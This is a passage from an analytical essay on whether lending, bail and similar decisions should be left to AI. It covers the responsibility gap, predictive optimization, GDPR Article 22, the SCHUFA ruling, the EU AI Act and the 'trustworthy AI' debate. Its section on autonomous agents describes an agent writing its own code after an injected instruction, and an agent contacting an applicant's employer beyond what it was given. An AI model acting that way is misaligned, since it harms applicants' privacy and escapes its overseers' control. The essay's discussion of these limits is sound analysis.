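In Weizenbaum's terms, an ordinary loan decision is mostly deciding. The board picks the purpose and the cut-off, and the model calculates. The board's part needs judgement, such as how many wrongful refusals to accept for a given profit. So his argument gives the board a reason not to let an AI system set lending policy, but only a weak reason not to let it assess the nurse's file.

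The best reply to Weizenbaum is that some people would otherwise get no help. A patient on a year-long waiting list is choosing between a program and a year without a therapist. Weizenbaum could answer that a society that accepts the cheap substitute will stop paying for therapists. He may be right about some services, but that is a prediction about budgets that evidence could disprove.

### A hearing and reasons

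Courts have long held that officials should hear people before deciding against them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a similar right before a public authority takes a measure against them, and requires the authority to give its reasons. A private bank also controls something that people can badly need, although it is not a public authority.

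A hearing can improve the decision, because the nurse knows that she spent her two missing years working in a hospital abroad and the model may have no field for that. A better application form would capture such facts, but only for circumstances that somebody thought of in advance. Apart from making the decision more accurate, listening to the nurse treats her as a person whose account of her own life matters, even if the answer is still no. Giving her a reason also gives her something to dispute.

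People are not very good at explaining their own decisions, however. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. A loan officer could refuse the nurse because of her accent, write "insufficient credit history" on the form and sincerely believe it. Nobody can repeat the officer's decision with only the accent changed, whereas an auditor can change one fact in the nurse's file and run the model again to see whether the score changes.

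If reasons are what matters, a short scorecard may be a better choice than either the officer or the five hundred trees, because its stated reasons are the actual reasons for the decision. A hearing requires a person to listen, but that person could come in after an automatic refusal, provided they had the power to reverse it. The argument therefore supports reserving the appeal for a person more clearly than reserving the first decision.

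### Someone to answer for the outcome

When a bank officer treats an applicant unfairly, the bank can demand an explanation, and the officer can apologise or lose the job. It is harder to find the responsible person when a learned model does the same. The vendor trained it without writing its rules, the bank installed it in good faith, and the officer passed on the result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that it is unfair to blame people for what a learning machine does if they could neither predict nor control it, and pointless to blame the machine.

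Liability law can address part of this problem. Manufacturers often have to compensate people for defective products even if no employee did anything wrong, and a legislature could make banks liable for their models on the same terms. The directors can also answer for their decision to delegate. Under such a law, the bank would have to compensate the nurse for her loss, but she still wouldn't have a person who had looked at her case and could defend the result, if that is what she wants.

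Putting people into the process doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for it either. The Post Office had managers, investigators and lawyers at every stage of the Horizon prosecutions, and the postmasters still waited many years for an admission. Madeleine Clare Elish describes a further danger. A person near an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An officer who has to confirm three hundred scores a day could easily end up in that position. Whoever answers for a decision therefore needs enough time, information and authority to change it.

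### The case against predicting people

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, argues that a whole class of systems fails by its own standards, rather than that accurate systems are illegitimate despite their accuracy. The paper calls this class "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. The bank's model is a standard example. The paper raises seven objections, which would apply to the bank as follows.

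| Objection | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | The model predicts that the nurse might default, but not whether smaller monthly payments would prevent it |
| It is hard to measure what really matters | The records show who defaulted, but not whom a loan left worse off |
| The training data rarely match the cases to come | The model learned only from people whom earlier officers had approved |
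| Nobody can predict social outcomes accurately | Illness, divorce and redundancy cause defaults, and none of them is in the file yet |
| Adjusting the algorithm can't remove disparities between groups | A different cut-off doesn't give anyone the credit history that past lenders denied them |
| Letting people contest decisions uses up the savings | If every refused applicant can see an officer, the bank has to employ the officers again |
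| People change their behaviour to suit the system | Applicants learn to open another card account because it raises their score |

Wang and colleagues checked these objections against eight systems in use, in areas including criminal justice, child protection, hiring, health care and lending. The health care case is the clearest example of measuring the wrong thing. An American program used predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care. Black patients tended to have less spent on them than equally ill white patients, so the program gave them lower scores. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues calculated in 2019 that correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

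The evidence on the limits of prediction is also strong. In a contest that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades for children in more than 4,000 families. Although the teams had thousands of facts about each family, the best models did only slightly better than a simple one with four variables. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found something similar in 2018 about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A formula that used only age and number of past convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

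Lending is one of the harder cases for Wang and colleagues' argument, because a default is a definite event, it is close to what the bank cares about, and models rank borrowers by risk much better than chance. The first objection is still serious, and so is the one about past applicants. The nurse might be a poor risk on the standard terms and a good one on others, and the bank can't learn this from a model that predicts default on the standard terms.

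A critic can fairly reply that most of the seven objections apply to loan officers too. Officers also predict, from far fewer loans, and they don't learn what happened to the people they turned away. But officers differ from one another, so an applicant whom one bank refuses can try the next. If every bank in town buys the same vendor's model, they all refuse the same applicants, and a mistake that would have delayed someone by an afternoon keeps her from borrowing at all. Switching from officers to a model can thus make things worse for some people even when it lowers the average error rate.

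A milder position is to judge each system separately before anyone builds it. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, borrow the concept of validity from the social sciences, where it concerns whether a test measures what its users think it measures. They turn it into questions for people considering a predictive tool in a high-stakes area, including whether the predictive task is legitimate.

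### Agents outside human control

The arguments so far concern decisions about people. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, call for a limit on agents, whatever their task. They divide systems into five levels by how much of the program the model controls.

| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
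|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Picks one of several fixed paths | How each path works |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and what to feed into it | Which tools the program runs |
| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing |

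They object to the last level, where an agent can write its own code. At the earlier levels, developers control the code that an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. A multi-step agent at the bank might be able to read the nurse's file, ask her for a payslip and draft a letter, but it couldn't send her file to a stranger, because nobody gave it a tool for that. An agent that writes its own code could build the tool, either by mistake or because an attacker had slipped an instruction into a document it read.

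To support this, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and the news, and sorted the claimed benefits and risks under fourteen values. They found that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as users give up control. They also cite a night in 1980 when American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake.

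The mechanism is convincing, but the survey doesn't measure how large any of the risks are or how quickly they grow. Mitchell and colleagues also conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit, although they say assistance, efficiency and relevance can all improve as autonomy increases. They may mean that full autonomy adds little to what a multi-step agent can do. Programmers who use agents to write and run code would probably disagree.

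The paper's text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Its table of levels leaves out the constraints, so it would also put an agent that runs its own code in a sealed test environment at the top level. The prohibition is much easier to defend under the text's narrower definition, because a person can no longer stop an agent that meets it.

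Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that highly autonomous systems could offset human error and irrationality and help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that people should keep some control even over an artificial general intelligence, if anyone builds one. They do not object to semi-autonomous agents, so a bank could accept their argument and still let an agent decide every loan, as long as the agent used only tools the bank provided.

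### The people a refusal harms

The strongest reply to the fourth view is the third view's moral argument that keeping people in charge also does harm, and that those harmed never find out. In the earlier example, a board that kept the model out on principle would accept 14 more mistakes per thousand applicants than one that shared the work between officers and the model. Each mistake would mean wrongly refusing an applicant or leaving a borrower with a debt they can't repay.

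Formulas often do better than people when the two are compared. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared human judgement with mechanical rules in medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The two did about equally well in many of the studies, and people were clearly better in only 6% to 16% of the 136. For mortgages, Robert Bartlett and colleagues estimated in a 2019 working paper that American lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more than comparable white borrowers. Lenders that used algorithms also charged them more, but the gap was about 40% smaller than at lenders that dealt with people face to face.

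Liberty can be at stake as well as money. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide whether to release people awaiting trial. Their 2018 simulation suggested that following an algorithm's ranking could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime. The simulation had to estimate what people the judges had jailed would have done if released. But even if the true reduction were only a quarter as large, requiring judges to decide bail without the algorithm would keep many people in jail without reducing crime.

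This reply is strongest against arguments that rest on machines' mistakes, because people's mistakes have to be counted too. It is weaker against the argument for a hearing. Someone who believes that a defendant is entitled to face a judge doesn't have to claim that judges predict better, only that the entitlement justifies any harm from less accurate predictions. They should be willing to say what that harm is and who would suffer it. A judge can also consult the algorithm's ranking while hearing the defendant, which would keep the hearing and probably some of the algorithm's benefit.

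### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Legislators often decide in advance, for every bank, which decisions can be entrusted to AI. The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

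Under three exceptions, a company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person bring in a human, give their own point of view and contest the result. The Article therefore allows machines to make credit decisions under these exceptions and, for the most part, guarantees that the person can appeal to a human.

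Until December 2023, it was unclear whether the rule applied to credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The case reached the Court of Justice of the EU as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes as the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

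The Court held that the score itself can be the decision. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The German court had found that the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low, so the score clearly affected people significantly. The Court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank would have to but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

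The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception covers it. According to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court had to determine whether national law contained a valid exception.

The judgment makes it harder for a bank to avoid the rule by having an officer make the final decision. If a vendor calculates the nurse's twelve per cent and the bank's officers refuse nearly everyone above ten, the vendor has probably made the decision already. The Court gave no figure for how closely a bank must follow a score for the score to count as the decision. It also wasn't considering a bank that runs its own model, where there is no second company and so no gap in legal protection to close. But the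 EU's data protection authorities had already advised that token human involvement doesn't count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Officers often overrule a bad model but hardly ever overrule a very good one, so the better the model, the more likely its score is to count as a prohibited decision. Supporters of the third view would find this consequence perverse. Someone who holds the fourth view could reply that applicants most need a right to a person in this situation, because nobody at the bank is still in the habit of disagreeing with the score.

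A second judgment, in February 2025, dealt with trade secrets. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

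### Attempts to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. Member states appear to have listened, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, where national governments negotiate, dropped the change to the Article's structure.

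A less noticeable change was still in the text in May. Under the contract exception, automation has to be "necessary", and an applicant can argue that it never is, because an officer could have decided instead. Under the draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the fact that a human could also take the decision would not prevent a company from automating it, although the company should use the least intrusive of several equally effective systems. This change could matter more to a lender than the wording of the prohibition, since nearly every loan application is a step towards a contract.

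None of this was law by late October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, but talks could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own. Until the institutions agree, the 2016 text and the Court's broad reading of it still apply.

### The AI Act's tiers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates in July 2026.

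| Tier | Examples | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring; predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone | Nobody may sell them or use them | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Credit scoring, hiring, marking exams, assisting judges | Requirements that include data quality, logs and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices | The same requirements | 2 August 2028 |
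| Transparency cases | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Very little beyond ordinary law | |

Only the first tier bans any use of AI outright, and most of the banned practices would be just as objectionable if people carried them out without AI. The ban on predicting crime comes closest to the fourth view. Police may not use AI to assess someone's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits, but they may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts about a crime. The Act's preamble makes a milder version of Weizenbaum's point about judges, stating that AI may support them but that the final decision must remain a human activity.

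The bank's model is in the second tier. The Act lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, but not those that score only companies or detect fraud. Providers of some listed systems can avoid the high-risk rules by showing that the system does only a minor task, such as tidying up files. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, as a credit model does.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to an extent that suits its risks and autonomy. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. A bank that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training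 and authority.

None of this requires an officer to decide the nurse's case. A bank could let the model decide every application and have a small team watch the results, with the power to intervene. (Article 14 is stricter when a system identifies people from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.) The AI Act governs how the system works in general, and the GDPR gives the nurse a person to appeal to. Whether such oversight catches mistakes depends on how people behave when a machine advises them.

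The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but have been delayed. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July and, according to the law firm Cooley, took effect on 27 July. For now, Article 22 therefore gives the nurse more protection than Article 14.

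Some systems will stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. A provider that lawfully puts a model into service before the new date can keep supplying the same type afterwards without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives vendors a reason to launch by November 2027 and then leave the design alone. Credit models need regular retraining as the economy changes, and it isn't obvious when retraining counts as a significant design change. The amendment also weakened the general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

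### Models that serve every use

Sorting systems by use works well for the bank's five hundred trees, which can only score applicants. A general-purpose model can score applicants and also write birthday poems. Its developer has no single use in mind, so the model itself doesn't belong in any one tier.

The AI Act addresses this in two ways. It gives developers of general-purpose models duties such as documentation, with more for the most powerful models. It also shifts responsibility to whoever chooses what the model is used for. If a bank sets up a general chatbot to assess applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. That rule is sensible for a bank, which has records, lawyers and a regulator, but it is much weaker when a single officer pastes the nurse's file into a chatbot and asks whether she looks reliable. The officer may not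 think of this as credit scoring, and the bank may never learn of it.

AI agents make the boundary between decisions reserved for people and those left to AI harder to see. A landlord might ask an agent to find a good tenant, and the agent might estimate each candidate's ability to pay as one step among fifty. A candidate could then lose the flat because of a credit score that nobody chose to produce.

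From 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers other systems, such as general image generators, if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

That approach would be hard to copy for credit. An abusive image is harmful in itself, and a filter can often recognise one. But a paragraph about the nurse's finances looks the same whether she uses it to plan her budget or a lender uses it to turn her down. A developer could train its model to refuse the question "Should I lend to this woman?", but it could hardly refuse to summarise bank statements. The summary becomes part of a credit decision through what the lender does with it afterwards, which the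 developer can't see.

A limit based on how a model is used can therefore work for general-purpose models where an identifiable organisation makes the decision and somebody can inspect its records. Banks, employers and courts mostly fit that description, and they make many of the decisions that the fourth view would reserve for people. For agents, the bank could add a limit like the one Mitchell and colleagues propose, based on what a system can do. If no agent has access to the program that sends refusal letters, no agent can refuse the nurse on its own, whatever its task. An inspector could check that from the access settings without having to find out what anyone intended.

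## The view that trustworthy AI is the wrong goal

Checking an AI agent's access settings reveals something useful about it, but some critics would object to calling the agent "trustworthy" as a result. The philosophers among them argue that the word makes no sense when applied to a machine. Others say it mostly helps companies that want to sell AI and put off regulation. Some lawyers object to how the EU's AI Act uses the word, because they think the Act confuses deserving trust with carrying an acceptable risk. Someone could accept any one of these criticisms and reject the other two.

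### Whether anyone can trust a machine

The philosophical criticism starts from the difference between trust and mere reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier argued that trusting people means counting on their goodwill, not only on their habits or fears. She imagined a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers who no longer trust anyone involved may keep buying there if they have nowhere else to go, relying on the owner's wish to protect his profits.

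Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, tested AI against three accounts of trust that philosophers have defended.

| Account | What the trusted party needs | Ryan's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | A good enough chance of doing the job, whatever the motive | AI qualifies, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | Goodwill, and being moved by the fact that someone is counting on them | AI fails, because it feels nothing |
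| Normative | A commitment to the other person, and the capacity to take the blame for breaking it | AI fails, because nobody can hold it responsible |

Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter to show that the rational account is too broad. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and plan around it, yet few people would call him trustworthy. The bank's model is in a similar position, although it has no motives at all.

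Ryan's practical worry is that if people come to think of the model as the thing that deserves or betrays trust, the companies behind it may escape blame. He considers it absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decision, and he rejects Matthias's argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. He would replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and keep "trustworthy" for people and organisations.

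The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the same objection more bluntly in April 2019. He had just spent nine months on the European expert group that wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In an op-ed reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

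The group heard this objection while drafting the guidelines. Smuha (2019), who coordinated its work, says in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group added a paragraph explaining that the term also covers the people and processes around a system. That removes much of the disagreement, because Ryan does not object to trusting a bank or its staff. His remaining objection is that the guidelines still count the technology itself among the things people should be able to trust.

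Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting!*, defend calling even the technology itself trustworthy. They respond to the objection that something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations, and that AI systems have none of these. They accept that current systems lack motives, but deny that trust in AI has to meet the same conditions as trust between people. They propose two separate concepts with a common core. In both, the trusted party needs more than reliability, and the person who trusts is exposed to some risk. The additional requirement between people might be goodwill, while for an AI system it would be qualities such as fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy.

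Their main reason is that "reliable" leaves too much out. They give the example of skin cancer software that may do very well in tests but worse on dark skin. Ryan could reply that such software isn't reliable for those patients. Their point about opacity is harder to answer that way. A credit model could be equally accurate for everyone and still give the nurse no reason that she could dispute, and "reliable" doesn't describe what is missing.

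But even if "reliable" is too narrow, "trustworthy" doesn't have to replace it. The bank could ask for a model that is reliable, fair and open to inspection without mentioning trust. In *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) identify another way to keep the word, which is to stop assuming that people mean it literally. Engineers talk about metal fatigue without meaning that the metal is tired. The comparison is imperfect because an AI vendor may well profit if customers take "trustworthy" literally, whereas nobody profits if the public takes "fatigue" literally.

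Nguyen gives a different reply in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. He thinks that besides trust in people, there is a kind of trust that consists in no longer asking whether something will work. Climbers trust a rope in this sense when they stop thinking about whether it is reliable. He argues that this isn't just trust in the manufacturer, because a climber with an old rope has to decide whether to trust that particular rope after years of use, and the maker's intentions don't settle that. He adds that the builders of machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work, so trust in the builders can't explain all of people's trust in the systems.

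This describes a loan officer who, after a year in which the model made no obvious mistakes, stops wondering whether its scores are right. She has no view about its goodwill. If Nguyen is correct, trust in a machine is possible and probably common, though it may be unwise. A trustworthy model would be one she could safely stop questioning, which is a much higher standard than passing a list of checks. That standard is also hard to reconcile with the official frameworks, which call for people to keep monitoring the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. By that standard, a law that requires human oversight of a credit model lets banks rely on the model but not trust it.

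The philosophical objection therefore seems right about responsibility and about a model's lack of goodwill, but it does little to undermine the frameworks. ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as an ability to meet expectations in a verifiable way, which does not require a system to have motives, and a bank could carry out every check in NIST's framework under another name. The term is also unlikely to change. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* takes the objection seriously but concludes that, realistically, people will go on using the phrase.

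### Agents with discretion

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI (systems built for specific tasks), and Zanotti and colleagues assumed that current systems have no motives. Both wrote before companies widely used AI agents. The philosopher Karen Jones's 1996 account of trust could include such systems. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". She thought trust requires a will, but interpreted "will" broadly enough to include companies and government bodies.

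That generosity makes it harder to exclude AI agents on the ground that they have no feelings. A bank has no feelings either, yet most people think it can betray its customers. Ryan could answer that a bank consists of people who have feelings, and that it can bear responsibility, since a court can fine it and its customers can demand an apology from its directors. An AI agent owns nothing that a court could take, and it can't resign. On the normative account, then, the important difference between a bank and an AI agent is that people can hold the bank to its obligations. Making agents more capable wouldn't remove that difference, although changing the law might.

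Agents do change the argument in another way, because they have discretion. Baier analysed trust as one person letting another look after something valuable, with some discretion over how to do it. The bank's scoring model has no discretion, because it only turns a file into a number, but an agent that handles the whole application has a good deal of it. Suppose the agent writes to the nurse's current employer to confirm her salary, which reveals that she is trying to borrow money. The bank never forbade this, and the agent may have got the salary right.

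Baier's own example is a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. The babysitter may mean well, but has acted in an untrustworthy way by taking on more than the parents handed over. Baier thought that normal people can pick up the cues to such limits. A bank can't assume that an AI agent can, so it has to test how the agent behaves in situations its instructions don't cover, and an accuracy figure doesn't measure that. "Reliable AI" is therefore a less complete substitute for "trustworthy AI" than it was in 2020, because it is harder to say in advance what an agent with discretion should reliably do.

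### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger also objected on political grounds. In the same op-ed, he described talk of trustworthy AI as a way to develop future markets, with ethical debate as decoration for a large investment strategy. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) defined "ethics washing" as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Wagner had already made the charge, using the same term, in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*.

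His main evidence was what happened to the "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out completely. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that the group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draft them. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members then pressed to remove the term "red lines". Both that term and the word "non-negotiable" were removed from the final text, which used "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Another account from inside the group, DataEthics.eu's *A human-centric approach to AI*, confirms that the final version describes these concerns only in very general terms.

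Industry was well represented. Of the 52 members, 23 came from companies, and Klöver and Fanta count 26 when they include lobbying associations. Metzinger counted only four philosophers. Ursula Pachl, who represented a European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta that the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope had made sure the term was deleted. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment, so this account is one-sided.

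Other details fit the charge less well. A company employee helped to draft the red lines. A section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control, was also removed, but academics seem to have applied the decisive pressure. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if it stayed in. Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) also quotes Metzinger's praise for the way the guidelines build on European fundamental rights. Häggström had worked with him on some of the failed passages and shared his disappointment.

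In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger called the basic European idea of selling trustworthy AI exactly right. He explained that if people can't trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, technology they can trust might give Europe a competitive advantage. A company that advertises safe lifts does nothing wrong if the lifts are safe. The claim becomes a problem when it commits the seller to nothing, as when a vendor prints "trustworthy AI" on a brochure without promising a particular error rate.

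Smuha defends the group by arguing that its guidelines were never meant to replace law. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidance, and the group wrote in the guidelines that they were not intended to replace or deter regulation. In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines came out, the same experts published policy recommendations. They asked the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider compulsory traceability, auditing and prior oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. They also recommended that rules depend on risk, as Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported, and the AI Act later took that approach.

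Smuha adds that the group worked by consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the rest. But consensus also lets industry block a text, which weakens this defence. Metzinger says this is what happened to the red lines. Smuha is more persuasive on whether everything became negotiable. The final guidelines state that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that a system should not go ahead if there is no ethically acceptable trade-off. They do not list the systems that fail this test.

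The AI Act has since given some legal force to three of the four drafted red lines. It bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places to a few purposes, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Only the rule on social scoring comes close to the outright ban that Metzinger wanted. The fourth red line, on weapons, has no counterpart in the Act, which doesn't cover military uses. If the guidelines were meant to prevent regulation, they did not succeed.

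The guidelines could still have delayed legislation. Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because members feared that the guidelines wouldn't be finished in time. That is direct evidence that work on ethics displaced work on law, but the pause lasted only about five months and the group still met its June deadline. The Commission was slower. Its incoming president had promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days, but in February 2020 the Commission published a discussion paper instead. Two ethicists from the expert group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The formal proposal followed in April 2021. Nobody can say whether it would have come sooner without the guidelines, and it might have been worse prepared.

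DataEthics.eu's *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* sets out six minimum criteria for taking an ethics initiative seriously, and judging an initiative by them is fairer than judging it by anyone's motives. The European group did well on several. It took comments from more than 500 outsiders, drew its principles from fundamental rights, and explained how its text related to existing law. It did worse at explaining its decisions openly, since the public learned about the red lines from interviews with disappointed members. It also provided no independent oversight, so companies that claimed to follow the guidelines assessed themselves.

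### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Now that a binding law exists, critics can ask whether it is based on the right idea of trustworthiness. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, reviewed research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector. They concluded that the EU has adopted a simplistic idea of trust and is overselling what its regulation can do.

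The AI Act is supposed to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI. Laux and colleagues argue, roughly, that it treats a system as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable and leaves much of that judgement to developers and technical experts, while citizens' trust also depends on other things. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) describes two that they stress, the legitimacy of government institutions and people's trust in those who design and deploy the systems. A system could therefore satisfy the Act and still be distrusted. In an earlier version of the paper, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) also warned that people's actual trust might not match the trustworthiness of the systems in use, so people might trust a system too much.

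Health care illustrates what a risk assessment can miss. *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust* (Solaiman, 2025) discusses the criticism that the Act pays too little attention to relationships among patients, clinicians and regulators. A patient can't learn from a diagnostic program's certificate whether her doctor will listen when she says the diagnosis doesn't fit her symptoms.

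One answer is that a law shouldn't try to produce trust. A government could raise trust with an advertising campaign without changing any AI system. It does better to make systems deserve trust and let people decide whether to trust them. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust, and presents this as a reason to ask whether trust has any role in the Act. A defender could call the omission sensible and apply the charge of overselling to politicians who promise that the Act will make people trust AI, rather than to the rules. The Act also requires logs, good data and human oversight, so acceptable risk is not its only test.

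This answer doesn't address who decides what is acceptable. Two credit models could each wrongly refuse 30 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid. Suppose the first makes its mistakes at random, while the second makes all 30 among the 50 applicants who have recently returned from abroad. An expert will see this difference by breaking the results down by group. But technical skill can't settle whether the nurse and people like her should face a 60% chance of wrongful refusal so that the other 950 applicants face none, and the vendor has no special standing to decide that.

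EU lawmakers disagreed over how much risk may remain. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Commission wanted developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the Parliament wanted to consider what was reasonably acceptable. Read literally, the Commission's wording could require a vendor to keep spending for ever smaller gains in safety. The summarized paper favored the Parliament's approach partly for that reason. The Act as adopted requires risks to be reduced as far as technically feasible and the remaining risk to be judged acceptable. A reasonableness standard is more practical, but it makes Laux and colleagues' objection more pressing, because someone has to weigh the vendor's costs against the applicants' losses.

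Laux and colleagues recommend a more participatory approach, but industry could dominate it. Some members of the expert group thought this had happened there, even though the group brought together companies, academics and civil society, consulted the public and worked by consensus. Companies can pay people to attend every meeting, whereas people who are refused loans have no association and often don't know that a model made the decision. Participation also doesn't guarantee trust, since people who take part and lose the argument may become more suspicious than before.

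The final Act goes a little further than the proposal that Laux and colleagues first criticised. As adopted in 2024, it requires a bank that uses a high-risk credit-scoring system to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The preamble suggests that organisations could involve representatives of the affected groups in such assessments, but the bank doesn't have to invite them or follow their advice.

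### What the critics would change

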